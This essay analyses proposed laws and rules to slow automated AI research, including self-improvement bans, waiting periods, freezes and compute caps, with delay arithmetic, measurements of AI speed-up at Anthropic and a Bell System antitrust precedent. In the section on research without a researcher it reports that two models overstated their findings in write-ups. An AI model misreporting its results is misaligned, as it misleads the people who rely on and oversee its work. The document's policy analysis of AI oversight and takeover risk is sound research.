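|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code to filter training data | Probably legal | Depends on what else the model could do | Illegal if it helps to build a much more capable general model |
| Proposes a new training method | Unclear | Depends on what else the model could do | Illegal if the method advances AI towards superintelligence |
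| Runs a whole training project | Illegal, if building a successor counts as self-improvement | Illegal, since the model has shown the capacity | Illegal if the project advances AI towards superintelligence |

The scope of the ban in Khanna's bill depends largely on what "self" means in "self-improve". A model that filters data or runs a training project usually improves its successor without changing its own weights. The ban is meant to stop this loop of models improving their successors, but would miss it if "self-improve" meant only that a model changes itself. If the term covered any contribution to a successor, the ban would apply to data filtering and much of the ordinary programming at every frontier company.

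A natural compromise is to ban only work that a model does without people, but this rule would be hard to apply to training methods. Suppose a model proposes a method, another model tests it overnight, and an engineer reads a one-page summary and approves it. The engineer made the decision but may have understood very little of it. If a signature were enough to make the project legal, developers would simply get one, so the law would have to specify what the person must check and how long that should take.

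The Sanders and Casar bill avoids these questions because its ban depends only on what the model can do. The same model could probably perform all three tasks. A company that used it only to filter data would violate the law just as much as one that let it run every project, so the bill would give a company already in violation no reason to avoid the riskier use. The waiting period doesn't distinguish between the tasks either. It would bar a new model from all three if they contributed to a future frontier model, and would let an older model do them all.

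The draft agreement would classify the data filter by its effect. A good filter lets a developer train a better model with the same chips, which is the kind of progress the agreement is meant to stop. The same code could also clean the records for a small medical model, and no one could tell from the code alone which use its author intended.

### The case for narrower action

The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a think tank in Washington, would do less for now. It examined the July statement by employees of frontier companies and found support for their claim that AI research is heading towards full automation. It was less sure how much this would speed up progress or what harm might follow. IFP proposes five criteria for policies in the near term:

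- they should focus on serious and irreversible harms;
- they should slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible;
- they should be worth having even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- they should not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- they should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

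The aims of the Sanders and Casar bill meet the first criterion, but the bill does badly on the second because its precursor ban would take widely used models off the market. It also does badly on the third, because pausing all large models would sacrifice a great deal if the danger turned out to be small. A department that decides which companies may build AI is clearly open to misuse. Khanna's bill interferes less with existing products, but its licensing agency raises the same worry.

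IFP's 23 recommendations are mostly preparations. They include federal transparency rules for automated AI research, at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the government's AI testing body), and work on technology to verify what data centres are doing. Two House bills are similarly limited, and neither would prohibit a whole category of research in advance. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

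IFP proposes a staged response if the danger becomes clearer. The government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. Once a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move chips and staff from that activity to serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. IFP expects that even then, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. It also warns that without a plan, a frightened public may demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

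The sponsors of the two bills and IFP disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is uncertain. Khanna's bill would stop the activity first and let it resume once federal safeguards existed and the new agency had approved it. The Sanders and Casar bill would lift its pause on large models once rules existed, but its separate ban on systems that can automate AI research would not end with the pause. IFP would let automated AI research continue until a company crossed a threshold, which works only if the government sets the threshold in time. IFP asks how much time policymakers will have to decide, if capabilities keep growing exponentially. Its third criterion makes the problem worse, because it favours measures with few downsides if the risk proves small, and a rule strong enough to slow a fast-moving loop would probably have large ones. But the signs of such a loop were mixed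 when IFP reviewed them. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new and higher trend, while independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

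## How far AI already speeds up AI research

Most published figures on how much AI helps researchers compare working with AI to working without it. That difference is the most that any ban on AI assistance could remove. A waiting period would still let researchers use the previous model, so it would remove only the additional help the newest model provides. There is much less evidence about how large that additional help is.

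### From lines of code to research

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat below four.

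METR researcher Kwa (2026) explains why producing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. Coding is only part of the job, perhaps half. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. People also now ask for programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

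Kwa estimates research output from code output using a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power reflecting its importance and multiplies the results. If coding was half of a researcher's work and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times the research output per person. Correcting for wordy code, using the middle of the trial's range, reduces the increase in code to about 4.4-fold. With that figure, a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than high-stakes code gives 1.84 to 2.08 times the research output. Help with tasks other than coding would raise the estimate. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 times, and notes that others at METR disagree.

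The poll is weaker evidence than the code. In the same early trial, open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower, though inexperience with the tools explains part of that. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a true fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

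### Waiting for the chips

Suppose a researcher spends two days writing the code for an experiment, which then trains a small model for five days. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the whole cycle shrinks from 7 days to 5.25, a speed-up of one third. Even instant coding would only cut it to 5 days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that have not become faster limit the speed of the whole process. The same thing has happened at Anthropic, where staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

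Researchers can use the hours AI saves them to prepare more experiments. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher told METR people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement. But the additional experiments also need chips, and O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster researchers mostly shift the bottleneck to hardware, because testing an idea still takes cluster time, electricity and clean data.

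Greenblatt has proposed a formula for this trade-off, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour here means the effective work of people and AI together. If each researcher gets 2.83 times as much done while the supply of chips stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast. Doubling its speed would take about 3.5 times the labour. The exponents are rough guesses, but in any formula of this kind, research speeds up by much less than researchers' productivity does.

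Faster coding can ease the shortage of chips when it is used to speed up the code that runs experiments. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating these multiples as real savings in training, because they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves. Engineers at a frontier developer have presumably already removed most of the easy waste from the programs they use every day.

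Companies also keep buying chips. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which under Greenblatt's formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year with no further help from AI. A waiting period would not affect that growth in compute.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how fast the models themselves have improved. For eleven weeks between August and October, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

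Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. The estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic's latest internal models were added, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

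METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. Taking every model away from Anthropic's researchers would therefore cut the present rate of progress by a little under 40 percent. The loss might be somewhat larger, because staff were already using AI during the earlier period, so the old pace of 1 includes some of its help.

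In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, after accounting for the compute used to run experiments. When AI lets researchers prepare more experiments, the company has a strong incentive to assign more chips to running them, and those chips produce some of the gain. METR had ruled out faster growth in compute, but it was referring to the compute that trains the models. By the same arithmetic as before, Tadepalli's estimate implies that a total ban would reduce the present pace by less than a quarter. Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict research compute. However, the effects of AI and compute are not fully separate, because some of the extra chips would be little used if AI stopped preparing the extra experiments.

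Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts the doubling and estimates how much more research labour it implies. Models improve because developers use more chips for training and find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the improvement. If the supply of training chips keeps growing at its old rate, developers have to find better methods three times as fast for total progress to double in speed. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips for experiments stay the same, finding methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra's assumptions give a range of four to nine times, which Cotra raises to about ten because researchers have already found the easiest improvements.

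That is four times Kwa's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. In July, Kwa worked out how much more research the extra code was worth, while Cotra estimates how large the gain in labour must be to explain a doubling of overall progress. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the assumed acceleration. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the figure METR got from all developers' models, the steps in the example above give a little over three times the labour. Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls in October, in which Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

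Outsiders are unlikely to be able to determine how much AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check METR's reasons. Halfway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

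A regulator relying on Anthropic's public statements would have seen even less. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

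### Research without a researcher

All these gains go to people who use AI as an assistant, and models do much worse when they have to produce the research themselves. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

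In a more favourable example, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the gap between poor and perfect supervision they closed. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

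AI seems weakest at judging what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 percent of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A good researcher with Claude is therefore still much better than Claude alone. METR likewise reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

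For now, a ban on using the newest model would deprive researchers of a better assistant, but they could carry on with an older one. If a company's models ran its research, and only the newest could do so unaided, a ban would put people back in charge of every project until it was lifted.

### The newest model against the one before

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a trained model further training, run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

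This probably overstates what a short waiting period would remove. Anthropic had other models between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, so researchers barred from Fable 5 for two weeks or two months would still have had something better than Opus 4.6. A nine-month rule would have limited them to older models. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a participant can time the script after every change and see at once whether it helped. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 achieved only 2 percent.

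Even if Fable 5 made researchers 1.8 times as productive at everything they do, research would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on chips. By Greenblatt's formula, it would go about 1.4 times as fast as with Opus 4.6. Sending researchers back to the older model would therefore slow the search for better methods by about 28 percent while the ban lasted. Model progress would slow by less, since training compute would keep growing. The total delay in days would depend on the length of the wait and how often new models arrive.

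Anthropic's code figures suggest that the extra gain varies a great deal from one period to the next. In the last quarter of 2025, when staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, each person merged 2.5 times as much code as in the years before AI. The multiple rose to 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026, when Mythos Preview was available inside the company, and to 8 in the second quarter. By Kwa's square-root rule, each researcher's output rose by about half in the first quarter of 2026 and by about 17 percent in the second. A waiting period would have slowed Anthropic far more around the arrival of Mythos Preview than a few months later.

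Some of that growth came from staff learning to hand work to agents and engineers building tools around them, rather than from better models. During a waiting period, researchers could apply those skills and tools to the older model. They would also benefit from any work the newest model had already done for the company under the permitted uses. Under the terms of Anthropic's trial, for example, a new model could spend its first two weeks fixing security flaws, which would free the engineers who normally do that work to help with the next model.

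## How much delay a rule on older models would buy

Researchers can keep using the previous model during a waiting period, so each wait delays their work by less than its full length. But these delays add up across models, so the total can be longer than a single wait.

### The delay from one new model

Let L be the length of the wait, v_old the speed of research with the last permitted model, and v_new the speed with the new one. Without the rule, the company would work on the next model at speed v_new from the first day. Under the rule, it works at v_old for a time L and completes v_old × L of the work. With the new model, researchers would have done that much in a time of L × v_old / v_new. After the wait, research goes at the same speed either way, so the delay is the difference between the two times:

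delay = L × (1 − v_old / v_new)

If the wait is 60 days and the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. If the new model makes research 1.4 times as fast, roughly what Greenblatt's formula implies for Claude Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.6, the company loses 17 days. If it speeds research up by only 5 percent, the company loses less than three days.

The formula holds only if the wait is shorter than the time it takes to build the next model. If researchers finish that model before the wait ends, the rule slowed them only while they were building it, so the delay is smaller than the formula gives.

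### Adding up the generations

Suppose each generation of model takes 12 months of work at the initial research speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research. If developers can use each new model for research immediately, five generations take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, or 23.25 months in total.

With a two-month wait before researchers can use each new model, the first generation still takes 12 months, because they already have the model they start with. In the second, they spend two months at speed 1, which completes 2 of the 12 months' work. The other 10 take five months at speed 2, so this generation takes 7 months instead of 6. The third takes 4 months and the fourth takes 2.5, each also a month longer than without the wait. In the fifth, researchers work at speed 8 and finish in 1.5 months, before the wait on the fourth model is over. The total is 27 months, which is 3.75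 months longer than without the wait.

In this example, the fixed wait makes the second generation take 17 percent longer and the fifth take twice as long. Real research would not double in speed so regularly, but the effect of a fixed wait can grow quickly as research speeds up.

A waiting period also acts as a speed limit. Without one, each generation in this example would take half as long as the one before, and any number of them would fit into 24 months. A wait of any length prevents this, because the speed of research at any moment depends on a model that already existed one wait earlier. Progress can still become very fast, with the sixth generation taking one month.

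Developers usually release a series of modest improvements rather than a few models that each double the speed of research. Each smaller step causes less delay, but the total delay is larger. Doubling the speed in one step causes a delay of half of L. Doubling it in two equal steps causes a delay of about 0.29 L each time, or about 0.59 L altogether. As the steps get smaller, the total approaches L × ln(final speed / starting speed), where ln is the natural logarithm. If AI eventually makes research ten times as fast, a 60-day wait causes a total delay of about 2.3 × 60 = 138 days. This approximation also fails once the loop becomes fast compared with the wait.

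### The published estimates

The published estimates for waiting periods come from a computer model of AI progress that the AI Futures Project maintains. Its forecasts depend heavily on how quickly AI takes over programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate when coding will be fully automated from how much faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. They subtract one from this speed-up to get the gain, estimate how long the gain takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, a speed-up of 3 is a gain of 2, so after one doubling the gain is 4 and the speed-up is 5.

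The delay estimates concern three later milestones. The earliest is full automation of AI research, when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The next is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The last is superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at virtually every mental task. Lifland estimated the delays to the first two, and Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

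| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The figures differ mainly because they measure delay to different milestones. More models go through a waiting period before superintelligence than before full automation of AI research, so the total delay to superintelligence is longer. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because both use the same model and any mistake in it would affect both.

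The estimates also fit the simple arithmetic. The delay to superintelligence is 2.6 times the wait when the wait is 14 days, and 2.1 times when the wait is 60 days. The multiple is above one because the delays add up. It is probably lower for the longer wait because, late in the process, developers can build a new model in less than 60 days.

Häggström calculates a delay of 84 days from six 14-day waits, which amounts to setting v_old to zero in the formula. If each generation doubled the speed of research, six waits would delay progress by 42 days, close to Gould and Bostock's 37 days. The match is partly coincidental, because their result doesn't require exactly six generations.

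Amodei argued in September that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days falls well short of that. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months. The required wait is probably longer, because each additional day of waiting adds slightly less delay than the last. The initial 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would therefore be too short to delay superintelligence by a year.

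The estimates also assume that the rule starts in January 2027. Lifland considers that date optimistic, and no such law is close to passing. A late start would lose much of the delay. By Lifland's figures, about two months of the delay to white-collar automation builds up before AI research is fully automated. If the rule took effect only once AI research was fully automated, a 60-day wait would probably delay white-collar automation by about a month and a half.

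There may not be much time to pass such a rule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. They revised their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Before that, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50 percent chance of full automation before 2029. Lifland's delay figures are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could easily be much shorter or longer.

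A different view of what is difficult for AI gives a much later date. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model by dividing research judgement into two skills. The first is picking small-scale results that will still hold in a full-sized model, which AI can practise because a larger experiment soon shows whether it was right. The second is recognising whether a better test score means a more useful model, which may become clear only after people have used the model for real work.

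If AI improves equally fast at both, the adapted model predicts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027, close to the AI Futures median of July. If it improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. That 20-month difference is far larger than the effect of a 60-day wait. The approximation above suggests that a wait would add a similar number of days in either case if research eventually sped up by the same amount, because the delay depends on the total speed-up and not on how long it takes. Four more months would be a much larger proportional addition to a process that finishes in mid-2027 than to one that lasts until 2029.

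### Longer lags, freezes and compute caps

The table below applies stronger rules to the earlier example and shows how many months each generation takes. In the "freeze" column, no model more capable than the first new one may do AI research, so research speed never exceeds 2. In the last column, a compute cap halves research speed throughout.

| Generation | No rule | 2-month wait | 9-month wait | Freeze | Half speed |
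|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 10.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 23.25 | 27 | 36 | 36 | 46.5 |

The AI Futures Project offered a nine-month lag only as a best guess. In the example, a nine-month wait delays the fifth model by 12.75 months. That wait is 4.5 times as long as the two-month wait but causes only 3.4 times the delay, because researchers often finish the next model before the wait is over.

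A real nine-month rule would also force researchers back to older models as soon as it took effect, which the example leaves out. If it started in January 2027, they could use only models that had finished training by April 2026. At Anthropic, that would still allow Mythos Preview, which staff were using in the first quarter of 2026.

In the example, a capability freeze and the nine-month lag both delay the fifth model until month 36. The sixth generation then takes 2.25 months under the lag, because better models keep becoming available, but another six months under the freeze. In practice, generations would also get shorter under a freeze, because companies would keep buying chips for experiments, even though the best permitted model would stay the same.

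The weakness of a freeze is that research would speed up abruptly when it ended. By month 36, the company has a model that could do research at speed 32 but is using one that works at speed 2. If the regulator lifted the freeze then, research would become 16 times as fast, and the sixth generation would take about 11 days. Ending the nine-month lag at the same point would make research eight times as fast.

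AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* discusses limits on training compute that create a similar reserve of unused capability, called an overhang. It argues that a restriction causes faster progress later only if the policy suddenly ends or someone evades it, and if progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been. A freeze could meet both conditions. A regulator could avoid the jump by raising the permitted level in small steps, which would make the freeze more like a lag.

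*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a full pause precisely, because nobody knows in advance when a slowdown would be most valuable. A pause that comes too early stops work when extra time is of little use, and prevents people from learning when the critical period will be. It may even leave less time during that period. The essay prefers rules that a regulator can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate or a tax whose rate can change. A waiting period of adjustable length would also qualify.

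The date of the last model is therefore an incomplete measure of a rule's effect. People may need time most in the final generations, when they can study models nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. In the example, the last two generations take 2.25 months with no rule, 4 months with a two-month wait, 7.5 months with a nine-month wait, and 12 months under the freeze.

**A compute cap** that halves the loop's speed causes the longest total delay, but most of that delay comes early, when each generation takes a long time anyway. Each generation still takes half as long as the last, so the loop accelerates as sharply as before, and the last two generations together take only 4.5 months.

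A strict cap on computing power for capabilities research could plausibly halve the speed of the search for better methods. In the illustrative company that Dean and Larsen describe, 64 percent of computing power goes to this research. Capping it at 15 percent would leave less than a quarter of the computing power it had before. By Greenblatt's formula, with research labour unchanged, the search would slow to (15/64)^0.45, or 52 percent, of its former speed. The slowdown could be greater, because the cap also covers the chips that run AI researchers and train the final model.

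Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Halving the speed of the process would add about the same delay if it would otherwise take a year. They think the extra year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

A percentage cap also weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power triples every year, as Kwa estimates, 15 percent of it will be as much computing power as the original 64 percent after about 16 months. To hold the number of chips constant, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage.

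The AI Futures Project's August proposal was stricter. Under it, companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including capabilities research.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities much less. Lifland's modelling gives a median delay of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the run can start with better methods, and the chips reserved for it can be used for experiments. Lifland's estimate for a 14-day wait is several times larger because the wait would apply to every new model and would slow the research itself.

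### Choosing or combining them

The AI Futures Project's preferences have changed since August, when it recommended limiting either computing power or the models used for research, but not both. In November, elifland and romeo wrote that the best policy, politics aside, would combine a compute cap with a lag or a freeze. They expect the cap to slow research immediately and the lag or freeze to have long-term and structural benefits. They rate a cap alone as about equal to a lag or freeze alone, or slightly better, and would support whichever was clearly more feasible. They think it very possible that they will change their minds. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal deployment, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

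The example supports combining the two rules. Half speed adds 12 months to the first generation, while a wait adds nothing until there is a new model to withhold. After that, the wait keeps the newest model out of AI research however fast that research becomes. With both rules, the five generations take 50.5 months, a delay of 27.25 months. This is almost exactly the sum of the delays from each rule alone, so neither makes the other redundant.

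How well each rule works depends on whether researchers or chips limit progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which better methods come only from computing power spent on experiments. If computing power grew half as fast, the paper's measure of progress, the length of the tasks AI can complete, would also grow half as fast. In that model, taking away researchers' newest AI assistant would not affect the discovery of methods, so a waiting period would achieve nothing.

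But the paper's assumption also rules out an explosion driven by software alone, which is one of the main dangers a waiting period is meant to address. If AI could produce better methods quickly without more chips, a waiting period would matter much more. Greenblatt's formula falls between these positions and gives labour slightly more weight than chips. Uncertainty about how much weight each should get is another reason to use both rules.

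A compute cap, unlike a waiting period, frees chips for other work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to ask where the chips for safety research should come from. In the model, taking them from capabilities research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives, but it also prolongs the world's exposure to the risks at each level of capability. Taking them from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive.

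In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early reduces a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance to 14 percent. The best rule tested that also reduced capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. If Gan is right, a company could gain most of the benefit without slowing its capabilities research. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it cannot be used to estimate the benefit of a delay of many years. It also assumes that more computing power for safety research reliably reduces the danger, whereas one purpose of a delay is to give people time to find out what works.

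### What the estimates leave out

All these calculations simplify how a company would respond to the rule. The formula for a single wait treats research as one kind of work that goes more slowly with the old model, but researchers can change the order of their tasks. During the wait, they could do the work that gains least from a better model, such as running long experiments or deciding what to study next. They could save the difficult programming until the new model is available, and have detailed instructions ready for it. The wait would then delay research by less than the formula gives.

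The rule causes no delay if a company has 60 days' worth of work that goes equally fast with either model and does all of it during the wait. A full training run could fill much of that time, because the chips need weeks or months to complete it whichever model the researchers are using. But the company could use the wait for a training run only if the next model's design was ready when the wait began. As AI takes over more of the research, less of the work will go equally fast with either model.

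A waiting period that also stopped training would be harder to work around in this way, but it would risk the sudden jump Wang wanted to avoid. Under an ordinary waiting period, the company can use new methods in training as soon as it finds them, so it stockpiles mostly tasks.

Companies could also shift chips to experiments. If the 1.8-fold gain in the METR pilot applied to all research work, a company that lost Fable 5 would need about twice as many chips for experiments to keep research at the same speed, according to Greenblatt's formula. Dean and Larsen's illustrative company already uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, so it could not double that share, but it could take chips for experiments from customers or training runs.

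Tadepalli argues that companies put more chips into research when AI makes researchers more productive. If so, a company that lost access to its best model for two months might move chips from research to serving paying customers, and the wait would cause more delay than the formula suggests. A company worried about being overtaken would be more likely to move chips into research, which a compute cap would prevent.

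Estimates of delay also assume that companies obey the rule. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a rule on internal deployment requires checks on how companies use their chips, because a company could run the forbidden model on unmonitored computers.

Partial evasion reduces the delay in proportion. If researchers secretly use the new model for a fraction f of their work time during the wait, the delay becomes L × (1 − f) × (1 − v_old / v_new). For example, if a 60-day wait applies to a model that doubles the speed of research, full compliance delays the company by 30 days, and cheating a third of the time reduces the delay to 20 days.

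A company gains more from cheating when the newest model is further ahead of the permitted one. Under a two-month wait in the example, the newest model is usually twice as fast as the permitted one, so using it for a tenth of research time would speed up research by 10 percent. Under the freeze, the newest model is eight times as fast by the fifth generation, and the same cheating would speed up research by 70 percent.

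## The Bell System kept out of computing, 1956 to 1984

The delay estimates don't account for other companies taking up the work that a restricted company gives up. A relevant older case is the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. From 1956 until the early 1980s, a court order kept it out of commercial computing, even though its laboratory had invented the transistor, the electronic switch used to build computers.

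### What the decree allowed and forbade

The Bell System was a group of companies under American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T). Its operating companies controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). They bought their equipment from a sister company, Western Electric, which used research from another, Bell Labs.

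In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing Bell of shutting other equipment makers out of the market. The Defense Department objected because it relied on Bell Labs for military research and on AT&T to run a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Attorney General eventually asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do the company "no real injury". The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces as its own order. The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric but required the group to license its patents and stay within the telephone business.

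An appendix to *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981), a later ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, sets out the decree's terms. AT&T could provide only common carrier communications, which the decree defined as services whose charges were "subject to public regulation" under the Communications Act of 1934. The exceptions included work for the federal government, experiments to develop new communications services, directory advertising and anything "incidental" to the permitted business. Western Electric could make only the types of equipment that Bell's telephone companies used, apart from government orders and a few other products such as the artificial larynx. It also had to sell a subsidiary that made sound equipment for films, as Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time.

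None of these terms stopped Bell Labs from studying computers. Bell Labs could design a computer, and Western Electric could build it for a telephone exchange or the army, but neither could make and sell one designed for an insurer's accounts. Bell Labs produced the laser in 1957 and the Unix operating system in 1969, and its staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. Regulators set telephone charges to give AT&T a permitted rate of return, so the company had little reason to cut research.

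The ban did change what the laboratory worked on. Watzinger and colleagues found that a growing share of Bell's patents concerned telecommunications, the only business in which AT&T could use them itself. The proposed AI waiting period restricts research instead of sales.

The Justice Department could enforce the ban on sales by inspecting AT&T's books, interviewing its staff and asking the court to punish violations, with little need to look inside the laboratory.

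### The patents

The decree made Bell license all 7,820 of its patents issued before January 1956 without royalties. These made up 1.3 percent of the unexpired patents in the United States. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the product's price, and it could still charge a reasonable royalty for later patents.

The cut-off date gave Bell a reason to delay its pending patents, because only those issued after the decree would earn royalties. From the first half of 1955, when people inside the company probably knew the outline of the settlement, Bell's pending applications were published more slowly than comparable ones from other firms. The effect was limited, because Bell had filed more than 98 percent of the affected patents before 1953.

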